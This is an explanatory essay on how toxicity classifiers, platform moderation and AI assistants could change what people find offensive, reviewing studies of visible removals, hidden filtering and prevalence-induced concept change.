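# How AI moderation and assistants change what people find offensive

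## How offensiveness is judged, labelled and moderated

Online platforms use toxicity classifiers, models that score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is, to help choose which comments to remove, hide or move down the page. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, attach warnings to others and reword what people write. Both kinds of system draw on human judgements of what is offensive. Because they also influence what people read and write, they may in turn change what people find offensive. This possibility matters to anyone who compares old and new offensiveness labels to trace shifts in moral attitudes.

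*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives a sarcastic comment beginning "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." as an example of a remark on which raters could reasonably disagree. In an invented example, one rater in ten called this comment offensive in 2017. A news site's classifier still gave such remarks high toxicity scores because they resembled the insults in its training data, and the site hid them for nine years. When the site shows the comment to new raters in 2026, six in ten call it offensive.

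Several explanations would produce the same percentages in the 2026 labels. People may have lost patience with sarcasm for reasons unrelated to the site, or years without sarcastic comments may have made the few that slipped through stand out. The new raters may also differ from the old ones in age or background, or they may have answered a differently worded question.

Real surveys do find people becoming less tolerant, though by smaller amounts. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025) surveyed 1,501 New Zealand adults about swear words and slurs on television and radio. Among the 26 words also tested in 2021, the share of people calling a word totally unacceptable rose for 15, by at most nine percentage points, and fell for one. The survey did not cover online comments or examine moderation.

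### Judgements and norms

An offensiveness judgement is one person's view of whether, or how far, a remark is offensive. An offensiveness norm is a group's shared expectation about which remarks are unacceptable. Social psychologists split norms into a descriptive part, what people think others do, and an injunctive part, what people think others approve of. On a forum, the descriptive part is how often members think people there mock one another, and the injunctive part is whether they think the others would disapprove of mocking.

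What people commonly do, what they think others approve of, and what they personally find offensive can differ. Mockery may be common on a forum where most members dislike it, and a person may see a norm tighten without agreeing with it. The UK broadcasting regulator's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* describes research in which some participants worried that others increasingly criticised or judged people for terms that had once been acceptable. These participants were describing an injunctive norm (what others approve or disapprove of), and they may or may not have found the terms offensive themselves.

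The questions put to raters often blur the difference between their own reactions, their predictions of other people's reactions and their views on policy. One set of raters labelled Wikipedia comments using a definition of a toxic comment as "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion", which asks for the rater's own reaction. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) uses nearly the same definition, but its wording, "likely to make people leave a discussion", asks raters to predict how others will react. Other studies ask about moderation or broadcasting policy. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, asks annotators whether they personally consider a text hate speech and, separately, whether they would want a moderation model to report it. For Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand*, 4,289 UK adults said in March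 2026 whether words were acceptable on television before and after 9pm.

The word used in the question also affects how people judge a comment. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked small groups of online workers what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". For "offensive", a little over 40% mentioned insults, about a third mentioned attacks on someone's identity and a fifth mentioned profanity. "Toxic" drew the broadest answers, including comments that were off-topic or unconstructive. If researchers ask about toxicity in one year and offensiveness in another, their results could change even if nobody's views have.

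None of these questions measures a norm directly. To measure one, researchers would have to ask raters what they think most other people do or would object to. Toxicity labels are mostly raters' own judgements and partly guesses about other people.

### The moderation circuit

Moderation by classifier runs in a loop that starts with raters, the people a company or research team pays or asks to label texts. Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, is a typical case. Its raters saw each comment alone, without the comment it answered, and a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic (Yue and Vance, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 2026). Two thirds of the 1.25 million comments Yue and Vance selected have just four raters, so a single vote can decide the label, because a comment counts as clean with one "toxic" vote and as toxic with two.

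Raters often disagree. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. The researchers picked many comments of the kind people disagree about most, so the figure for ordinary comments is probably lower.

A classifier then learns which features of a text go with a toxic label. A simple classifier counts the words and word pairs in each comment and gives each a weight; newer ones use neural networks. The best-known classifier, Google's Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a comment is to be toxic. People easily misread this score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't measure how severe a remark is or how many raters would agree about it.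 In the study by Kumar and colleagues, only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated comments 90% likely to be toxic.

The platform chooses a threshold and acts on content whose score reaches it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor that began in November 2023. Perspective scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and Nextdoor hid those scoring 0.70 or above from the newsfeeds of 50,000 people. These people saw offensive posts 95% less often than a control group of the same size. Researchers often use 0.7 as well, and Hartmann and colleagues call such thresholds ad hoc. The trial tracked behaviour (visits, views, posts and reports) and did not ask members what they found offensive.

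Visible moderation covers removals, warnings, prompts and published rules that users can notice. It gives users evidence that somebody disapproves of a kind of remark, so it bears most directly on the injunctive part of a norm. Filtering hides or downranks content without telling its author or would-be readers, so it gives no such evidence. It does change which remarks people come across, and therefore their impression of what others say, which is the descriptive part of a norm.

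Eventually someone collects new labels, either to retrain the classifier or to study how views have changed. By then the raters may have spent years on moderated platforms, and the texts they label may come from those platforms too. The new data therefore includes any effect the classifier has had on people's judgements.

### Where assistants enter

Before assistants had many users, developers ran training text through Perspective and removed what it flagged, then used the same tool to grade what the finished models wrote. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and counted 29 that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it for evaluation. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate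 outputs and reduce harmful training data. Raters' earlier judgements of internet comments therefore partly shaped what assistants learned to avoid.

When an assistant refuses a request in conversation, it combines two steps of the circuit by blocking the text and letting the user know that something was wrong with it. When it suggests a rewording, it also supplies a replacement.

Assistants also rate comments. Yue and Vance gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the question that the Civil Comments raters had answered. The model called 22% of comments toxic, compared with 7.6% under the crowd's labels. Much of the gap came from comments that addressed someone directly. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or its variants and 51% of those with four or more such words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend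 you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". A platform that trained its next classifier on labels like these would start hiding remarks that hardly any human had objected to.

### Performative effects and independent change

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a general account of such loops. They call a prediction performative when decisions based on it influence the outcome it aims to predict. In their formal model, the data depend on the predictive model in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently. The prominent placement makes the visitor more likely to click on the video, and the click then seems to confirm the prediction.

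A toxicity classifier could have two kinds of performative effects, meaning changes in the world or in later data that its own outputs cause. Users might write fewer sarcastic put-downs, which changes the mix of texts. People might also come to judge the same put-down more harshly, which changes its label. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call the first kind of change covariate shift and the second concept shift. Only the second is a change in what people find offensive, and a yearly count of toxic comments cannot distinguish it from the first.

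A classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether it has influenced people's views. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a model fits the world as it is, from steering, where the model's use moves the world towards a state that is easier to predict. Retraining can reach a point where new data give no reason to change the model, which they liken to an echo chamber. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. So if a 2017 classifier still agreed with raters in 2026, people's views might have stayed the same without its influence, or it might have helped keep them the same.

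Independent change is the change in a norm that would have happened without the models, which makes it a counterfactual. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, and *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) refers to a baseline in which nobody deploys the system. In the zinger case, the share of raters who objected rose from 10% to 60%. If it would have reached 45% had the site never used a classifier, then 35 points of the rise are independent change and 15 are a performative effect. If it would have reached 70%, the classifier reduced the rise by 10 points. The site has records of the 10% and the 60%, but it has to estimate what the share would have been without the classifier.

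Researchers also need to specify what a site would have used in place of AI models. A site without a classifier would very likely still have been moderated, perhaps by staff, volunteers or lists of banned words, and those affect norms too. The estimated effect of the models therefore depends on which substitute researchers assume.

What people find offensive can also change independently of AI, through public argument, new laws or one generation replacing another. In the New Zealand surveys, the share of people who called the strongest misogynistic word on the list totally unacceptable fell from 72% in 2013 to 57% in 2021, then rose to 66% in 2025. The Broadcasting Standards Authority suggests that heated debate, including in parliament, led to the recent rise. The survey cannot test that explanation or rule out a contribution from online moderation, but the fall and later rise show that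 a difference between two rounds of labels may not reflect a steady trend.

### An early statement of the worry

In 2017, the year Perspective launched, Binns, Veale and colleagues tested in *Like trainer, like bot?* whether classifiers inherit the norms of the people who label their training data. They trained separate classifiers on men's and women's toxicity labels for 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each labelled by ten workers. Women rated comments slightly less toxic on average and agreed with one another somewhat less than men did. The classifiers caught 46% to 47% of the comments that men called toxic and 42% to 43% of those that women did. Training on men's rather than women's labels changed these rates by only about one percentage point, so the experiment is weak evidence that classifiers inherit the norms of one gender. The paper disclaims any general conclusion about gender.

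Binns and colleagues argue that even if a community agreed about every training label, an automated system would constrain future speech by what people had found acceptable in the past, whereas a healthy public sphere needs norms that can become either stricter or looser. They add that algorithmic enforcement of norms "could warp them in unforeseen ways". These effects would appear differently in new labels: holding a norm in place would reduce the change they show, while warping it would produce change that would not otherwise have occurred. Binns and colleagues did not measure either effect.

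Models could change what people find offensive in four main ways. People may learn from visible sanctions what a platform or its users disapprove of. Hidden filtering may alter their judgement by making some remarks rare, even though nobody announces a rule. Users may also adopt some of the judgements that assistants express through refusals, warnings and moral comments. Finally, if rewriting tools and word filters make softer phrasing the norm, blunt phrasing may start to sound ruder.

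## What people learn from visible removals and warnings

Suppose the news site in the zinger example had deleted sarcastic comments and left a notice in place of each one. Regular readers would have seen fewer put-downs, which would have made mockery seem less common (the descriptive part of a norm), and they would have learned from the notices that whoever ran the site objected to it (the injunctive part). But the notices could also weaken the first effect, because each one shows that someone broke the rules. A page full of them could make offences look common even though nobody can read the deleted comments.

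Platforms differ in whom they tell, so a deletion can teach its author one thing and other readers another.

| Measure | What the author learns | What other readers learn | Part of the norm it should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent hiding | Nothing | Offences look rarer | Descriptive, for readers |
| Deletion with a private warning | The platform objects | Offences look rarer | Injunctive for the author, descriptive for readers |
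| Deletion with a public notice | The platform objects | Someone broke a rule and the platform objected | Injunctive for everyone; descriptive in either direction |
| Public reprimand, remark left up | A moderator or another user objects | The same, and they can read the remark | Injunctive for everyone |
| Prompt before posting | Software classed the draft as offensive | Nothing, unless the author changes the draft | Injunctive, for the author |

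Platforms use published rules to state disapproval before anyone has offended. Grüning and Katsaros describe a trial on Nextdoor in which showing users a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments reported for review. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) cite another trial in which posting the rules of Reddit's science forum made new members more likely to follow them. Both trials measured behaviour rather than what users found offensive. Relaxing the rules, as Meta and X later did, could teach users that disapproval has weakened.

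### Experiments on perceived norms

In *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) built an online forum and varied the comments that people saw before writing their own. They paid 180 German residents to comment on nine pictures about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and poverty. A baseline group saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments under each picture. A second group saw only the friendly and neutral comments, a condition the researchers call moderate censoring. A third group saw three comments, all friendly (extreme censoring), and a fourth saw hostile comments with replies such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

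Three raters who did not know which group a comment came from scored 1,469 comments for hostility from 1 to 9. Moderate and extreme censoring lowered the average by 0.39 and 0.40 points, from a baseline of about 4.6. The critical replies lowered it by 0.14, which could be due to chance. Moderate censoring had a clearer effect on comments scoring 7 or more. Eleven people in the baseline group wrote 24 of these, while three people in the moderately censored group wrote four. The extremely censored group wrote 15, but one participant wrote seven of them, so this is poor evidence that heavy censoring provokes hostility.

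Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter never told participants that anything was missing, so their censoring was a form of filtering. Their result therefore bears on the descriptive part of a norm, since people wrote more mildly where hostility looked rare. Some may have copied the tone of the comments above theirs. The researchers measured only what participants wrote, not what they thought others approved of or what they themselves found hateful.

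The experiment's design may also partly explain the weak result for critical replies. Participants never returned to a thread, so they had no reason to expect a reprimand, and the replies were unfriendly. Another experiment, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, found that such counterspeech did reduce hate speech.

In *Breaking the Silence*, Sasse and Grossklags (2023) measured perceived norms directly and told participants when a moderator had stepped in. They asked 839 German speakers to imagine joining a Facebook group for residents of their city, and showed them three invented posts. Two of the posts were by women, and a man had left a sexist reply under each. One reply was a suggestive chat-up line to a student looking for a room, and the other called a mother uncaring for seeking a nanny. Each participant saw one of six versions. The moderator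 had either left the sexist replies up or deleted them with a notice, and had also reprimanded the men publicly, contacted them privately or done neither.

Participants rated how common sexism seemed in the group on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average rating was 2.06 when the moderator had deleted the replies and 3.37 when the replies were visible. Deletion had a large effect, accounting for 39% of the variation that remained after setting the other factors aside. Adding a public reprimand to a deletion raised the ratings again by 0.86 standard deviations. Readers learned from the reprimand that the missing comment had been degrading, which restored some of the information lost in the deletion.

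Participants thought the group was most tolerant of sexism when the replies stayed up and the moderator did nothing. A note that the moderator had contacted the men privately lowered perceived tolerance by 2.25 standard deviations, and a public reprimand lowered it by 3.34. When the moderator had deleted the replies, a reprimand made no clear further difference.

The effects were this large partly because of the experiment's design. Participants had just read three posts, saw them again if they answered questions about them wrongly, and then judged a group they knew nothing else about. Members of a real forum have years of other impressions and may scroll past a notice. The experiment shows that people infer other people's standards from what a moderator does, but not how much one more notice would change a long-standing member's view of those standards.

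Field data on people who witness removals are less clear. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied two large Reddit forums, r/AskReddit and r/science, where moderators often explain a removal in a public comment. They compared people who commented in a thread containing such an explanation in June 2022 to similar users who had not. The witnesses went on to post more than the comparison group, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. The researchers could not see who had read an explanation, so they counted people who commented in the thread as witnesses. Every witness was therefore active on the day of exposure, while comparison users were assigned a random date, which may account for some of the extra posting.

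Visible moderation can also make bystanders less inclined to object. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* describes a two-day experiment on a simulated social network, in which participants saw harassing comments that had apparently been flagged by other users, an AI system or an unnamed source. Sasse and Grossklags report that participants flagged fewer of the later harassing comments when they could see who had flagged the earlier ones. Fewer complaints on a moderated platform may therefore mean that people are leaving it to others to object, even if they mind the remarks as much as before.

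### What authors do after a removal or a warning

Much more evidence concerns the people whose posts a platform removes. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments that US adults wrote on Facebook in the summer of 2022. A Facebook classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, a narrower and more serious category than offensive remarks. Facebook hid a comment if its score passed one threshold, and others could see it only by changing a setting. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the commenter, and other users saw no sign that the comment had existed.

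The researchers used Facebook's deletion threshold in place of random assignment. Comments scoring just above it are nearly the same as those scoring just below, but Facebook is much more likely to delete them. User reports lead to some deletions below the threshold, and other systems spare some comments above it. To account for this, the researchers divided the change in commenters' later behaviour at the threshold by the increase in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per commenter, each deletion would have prevented 0.12 violations on average.

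Among commenters with no recent violation, a deletion and warning led to 0.117 fewer violations over the next seven days, about half the 0.23 average for similar commenters just below the threshold for deletion. The warned commenters also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments that week than the usual 13. After three weeks, the difference in how much they wrote was no longer clear, but they still broke the rules less often.

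Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that hiding a Facebook comment had no detectable effect on the person who wrote it. Facebook had usually already hidden comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study in effect compares deletion and a warning with silent hiding. This suggests that people change their behaviour when they learn of a sanction, which fits Grüning and Katsaros's finding that hiding offensive posts on Nextdoor did not change members' behaviour. However, the Facebook data cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion. The study also measured the effect of hiding at a lower score than the effect of deletion, and hiding more flagrant comments might have had more effect.

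Deletions also affected people who received no warning. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, each deletion led to 0.88 fewer later violations by users other than the one whose comment was deleted. Facebook showed these users no trace of the deletion, so they cannot have learned from it. They may have behaved better because the thread was calmer, or because they had one less provocation to answer. These threads also gained about 13 fewer comments than similar threads, which received about 28, so there were fewer chances to break a rule.

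Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a violation whenever Facebook hid or deleted a comment, so a commenter who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would also appear to have reformed.

Katsaros and colleagues observed a similar adaptation on Twitter. Their trial ran for six weeks in early 2021 and included 219,052 users who had written at least one reply that an algorithm classed as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review such a reply before sending it, and the other half saw no prompt. The prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies, with no fall in replies overall. People sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and judged that 37 were less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 18 cases the user had only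 disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

The replies people drafted later are better evidence of learning, because Twitter classified each one before showing any prompt. Over the six weeks, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group composed five or more offensive replies. Some users had apparently begun to write differently before a prompt appeared. People also became more likely to send a reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt. Katsaros and colleagues did not measure whether users came to see their own or other people's tweets differently.

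Another field experiment on Twitter found no deterrent effect. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes the abstract of a paper whose author reported randomly chosen hateful posts. The reports made removal more likely, but the posters stayed just as active and were just as likely to post hate again. The people they had attacked became more active. Reporting a post did not guarantee its removal, which may have diluted any effect on the posters.

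In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) compared automated with human moderation in 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the senders by username into bots, shared team accounts and personal accounts, then tracked what the recipients posted. They counted an unusually steep drop in posting as self-censorship, unusually frequent further removals as resistance, and neither as compliance. The average probability of compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after a team account's, and 0.045 higher than after a personal account's. The average probability of self-censorship after a bot's message was 0.085 lower than after a team account's and 0.072 lower than after a personal account's.

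Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot's message as applying a rule and a human moderator's as expressing social judgement. If so, automated removals could make people comply without conveying much disapproval, and would have less effect than the same removals by a person on the injunctive part of a norm, meaning what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The study's data do not include a measure of how users understood the messages.

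As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a correlational design cannot show that the bots caused the better behaviour. Bots and people handle different removals. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as a new account or too little "karma" (points from other users' votes), compared with about 15% of those from personal accounts. Someone with a new account can comply by waiting, and a bot can check an account's age without a toxicity classifier. The gap in behaviour persisted within each type of violation and was wider for harmful or illegal content, the type closest to offensiveness, but that type made up only about 131,000 of the messages, or roughly 1%. Even for this content, human moderators may deal with the cases that bots fail to recognise, and forums that rely on bots may attract different users. Researchers would have to assign similar removals to bots and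 people at random to rule out these explanations.

### From "not accepted here" to "offensive"

A user who stops posting insults may have come to find them offensive, which is a changed judgement, or may only want to avoid another removal, which is compliance. In either case, the user may know that the forum disapproves of insults. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask people to rate the same remarks before and after a period of moderation, privately and away from the platform. None of the moderation studies above did this.

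Public behaviour may change more than private judgement. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* models people as wanting to say what they think but disliking seeming extreme among those around them. When they infer that a norm has tightened, they can soften what they say in public without changing their minds. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter cite research suggesting that a European norm against voicing hatred makes people more likely to express prejudice in private than in public.

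A known rule could still change how offensive a remark seems by changing what it conveys. "Another great zinger" may be banter on a forum where everyone trades put-downs. But if everyone knows that moderators delete put-downs, posting one anyway shows more contempt for its target, and a reader could reasonably take more offence. This change would be specific to the forum, and raters who see the comment on its own, as those for Civil Comments did, would have little reason to share it.

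Sasse and Grossklags asked participants whether some of the comments were disrespectful towards women. The question was meant to check that participants had noticed the sexist replies, but it also comes close to measuring private judgement. Participants who could see the replies gave an average rating of 4.61 out of 5, and the researchers report no overall effect of the moderator's reprimands on these ratings. The replies were so plainly sexist that the ratings had almost no room to rise. A milder remark would make a better test, because people disagree about it and a reprimand could change their opinion.

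In serious cases, the content of a message seems to matter more than its context. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to evaluate fictional posts modelled on real hate speech. The type and severity of the message affected their evaluations more than contextual factors did.

Court rulings offer more direct evidence about private attitudes. Like visible moderation, they show people what an institution accepts, though a supreme court has far more authority than a forum moderator. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* covers the US ruling of June 2015. In a controlled experiment, people who were told that a favourable ruling was likely became more supportive of gay marriage themselves and perceived more support among others. In a survey that followed 1,063 people over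 five rounds, perceived support rose after the real ruling, but personal attitudes stayed the same. The survey more closely resembles everyday moderation because its participants heard about the ruling amid everything else they read and discussed.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to people's other views, including religious ones, which keep their opinions from changing. An opinion about a sarcastic comment is probably tied to fewer other views, so it might change more easily. The article also mentions earlier research in which perceived norms did change personal attitudes over time. Years of visible moderation could therefore have effects that would not show up in a survey taken soon after a single ruling.

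### When moderation seems unfair

People can learn a norm from a removal only if they understand the reason for it and think the moderator speaks for more than a few people. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason, and 29% felt frustrated. Those who knew the rules or had received an explanation were more likely to think the decision was fair. This may be partly because people who already agree with a forum's rules are more willing to read them.

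People's reactions to a removal also vary with the explanation they get. *Common sense or censorship* reports an experiment in which 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal evaluated deletions of profanity and hate speech by human and algorithmic moderators. Participants considered the algorithms more transparent, especially when nobody gave a reason for the deletion. According to Zhou and colleagues, the experiment also found that directing people to general guidelines made a deletion seem less fair. In their own Reddit data, longer explanations were associated with more resistance, most strongly for harmful or illegal content, though most users showed no resistance.

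Participants in Sasse and Grossklags's experiment thought a reprimand was fairer when the sexist reply stayed up than when the moderator had also deleted it, by 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations. Sasse and Grossklags suggest that people want to see an offence before deciding whether the moderator treated its author justly. Deletion also changed the perceived norm most, by making sexism seem rarest, even though it gave readers the least chance to check whether they agreed with it.

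Resentment becomes a backlash when norms or attitudes move against the position an institution signalled. Clark and colleagues found a backlash in perceived norms after the US Supreme Court's Dobbs ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion. In a three-wave panel survey with 5,489 interviews, and in separate samples from the same three periods, personal opinions on abortion did not respond directly to the ruling, but people came to believe that public support for abortion was higher than they had thought. Clark and colleagues attribute the change in perceived support to heavy coverage of opposition to the decision. A removal that sets off a loud protest could likewise persuade users that many people see nothing wrong with the deleted remark.

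Private attitudes can also move against an institution. Inverse reported on research which found that anti-gay bias had been falling in 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose there after the 2015 marriage ruling. Co-author Eric Hehman said the researchers could not tell from the data why this happened, and suspected that the increase had since levelled off. If visible moderation provoked a similar reaction, people who resented a platform's rules might start to defend the remarks it deleted. Their new labels would then be more lenient because of the classifier, and researchers could mistake the change for a general loosening of norms.

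## How hidden filtering could change the judgement of what remains

Silent filtering is unlikely to cause the backlash that visible removals sometimes cause, because users do not know about it. It may still affect what they find offensive. People judge how rude a remark is partly by comparing it with others they have read, and a filter changes which remarks they read.

Suppose the news site in the zinger example hides every comment that scores above its threshold. "Did you even read the article?" scores just below the threshold, so it stays up. Before the site began filtering, readers saw it among insults and threats, but now it is one of the harshest comments on the page.

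Real filters are less precise. Because toxicity scores do not measure severity, a filter can miss a vicious remark without swear words and hide a friendly one with them. The Nextdoor filter described earlier hid nearly all offensive posts but cut views of offensive comments by only about 70%.

Two psychological effects suggest that people who see fewer offensive remarks will judge the rest more strictly. Prevalence-induced concept change is the tendency to widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. If insults nearly disappear, people may start to count curt questions as insults. Desensitization is a weaker reaction to offensive material after repeated exposure, so reactions may strengthen again once a filter reduces that exposure. Concept change should mostly affect borderline remarks, since people already agree about the clear cases, whereas renewed sensitivity should make severe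 remarks feel worse too. Either effect could make new labels stricter than old ones even if nobody argued for a stricter standard.

### When clear examples become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported seven studies of how people judge a category as its members become rarer. In the first, 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually made blue ones rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix of colours kept to the same standard.

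Four more studies with dots tested how robust the effect was. It persisted when participants knew that blue dots would become rarer, when the researchers paid them to keep their standard constant, and when the change was abrupt. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants called fewer ambiguous dots blue. If judgements of offensiveness work the same way, people should become more lenient about borderline remarks when a platform stops filtering.

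The sixth study used 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see a threat in faces they had earlier considered harmless.

In the seventh study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. Other people had already rated the proposals from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, then compared everyone's decisions on the first 48 and the last 48. Participants who had seen fewer unethical proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones at the end than at the start, while those who had seen a steady mix did not. The task resembles comment rating because participants made moral judgements about short texts, but the researchers did not ask what people found offensive in any of the seven studies.

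In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (2020), Devine, Neumann and colleagues repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 people aged 18 to 35 and 60 people aged 60 or over. Among the younger adults who saw blue dots become rare, the share calling one ambiguous dot blue rose from 19% to 73%. The share who would have refused permission for one ambiguous research proposal rose from 33% to 50%. Devine and colleagues chose these two items as illustrations, so the figures are not averages.

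The older adults' judgements changed less. The share who called the same dot blue rose from 30% to 58%, and their ethical judgements showed no statistically significant shift. In the dot task, they were also more inclined to repeat their previous answers, which would slow any change in their standard. If the same difference applies to comments, a filter's effect will depend on the age of a site's readers, and may not show up in labels from older raters.

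Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found a small effect with written descriptions. They asked 138 university students whether each of 240 short descriptions of a person indicated mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of descriptions that clearly indicated illness fell from a third to 4%. These students came to judge more of the other descriptions as signs of illness (p = 0.02). The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 65% chance of detecting such an effect, so the study needs repeating with more people.

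### A worked example

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, offers one explanation for these shifts. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), describe how it combines two comparisons. People consider where an item lies between the lowest and highest values they have in mind, and how it ranks among the items they have come across. For offensive remarks, the formula would be:

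J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is how severe a remark seems, and w is the weight people give to the range. R is the remark's position in the range, which is its severity minus that of the mildest remark people have in mind, divided by the gap between the mildest and the most severe. F is its rank, the share of remarks that are milder.

Suppose that severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that people give range and rank equal weight, and that a remark sits at 0.65. Before any filtering, the remark lies 65% of the way up the range and is more severe than 65% of all remarks. R and F are both 0.65, so J is also 0.65.

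The platform then hides everything above 0.70. The remark is now more severe than 93% (0.65 / 0.70) of what people see. If they still remember how bad remarks used to get, R stays at 0.65, and the remark's judged severity becomes 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.79. The same calculation gives smaller increases for milder remarks.

| Severity of the remark | Rank before filtering | Rank after filtering | Judged severity before | Judged severity after |
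|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Levari and colleagues warn that when people widen a category, they can miss a decline in the thing it describes. Suppose readers call a remark offensive when they judge its severity to be at least 0.75. Before filtering, they would call a quarter of all remarks offensive, and the filter hides all of these. After filtering, they judge remarks with a severity of about 0.62 or more to be at least 0.75, so they object to about 12% of the remaining remarks. If their standard had not changed, they would object to none of them.

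The result depends heavily on what people remember. Someone who joins the platform after filtering began may take 0.70 to be as bad as remarks get. R and F then both rise to 0.93, so the newcomer judges the remark at 0.93 rather than 0.79.

Exposure to worse material has the opposite effect. Albrecht and Spektor describe a later paper (2022) in which Levari made one category rarer but added more extreme examples of it, so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. The shift in judgement then shrank or disappeared. In the worked example, if readers also saw a very few remarks with a severity of 1.75, R would fall to 0.37 and their judgement of the 0.65 remark would return to 0.65. People who regularly read vicious abuse on another site may therefore stay tolerant of curt replies on a filtered one.

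The example also assumes that the platform hides 30% of all remarks, far more than most filters would hide. If it hid only 1% of the remarks people would otherwise read, a remark that ranked above 95% of the others in severity would then rank above 96%, and its judged severity would rise by about 0.005. The effect could be larger if people compare rude remarks mainly with other rude remarks.

### Doubts about the effect

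Another explanation does without any lasting change in people's standards. Robert Wilson, one of Devine's co-authors, had earlier modelled Levari's results as the combined influence of recent items and recent answers. In Wilson's model, the probability that someone calls a dot blue is 1 / (1 + e^−z), where:

z = general bias + a × current dot + b × past dots + c × past answers

The sums for past dots and past answers give the most recent ones the most weight. Past dots bias a judgement towards the opposite colour, so an ambiguous dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. Past answers have the opposite effect, because people tend to repeat themselves. Once blue dots are rare, nearly every recent dot is purple, which pushes judgements towards "blue" almost constantly. The same influences operate when the mix of dots is steady, so Wilson could use people's behaviour under those conditions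 to predict how far their judgements would shift when blue dots became rare.

If Wilson is right, the effect of a filter could wear off within minutes. Someone scrolling through a filtered feed might find a curt reply offensive, then label it acceptable in a task that also contains threats and slurs. If filtering instead changes people's long-term idea of what is offensive, they would apply the stricter standard in the task too. Albrecht and Spektor note that researchers do not yet know whether the shift is temporary or lasting.

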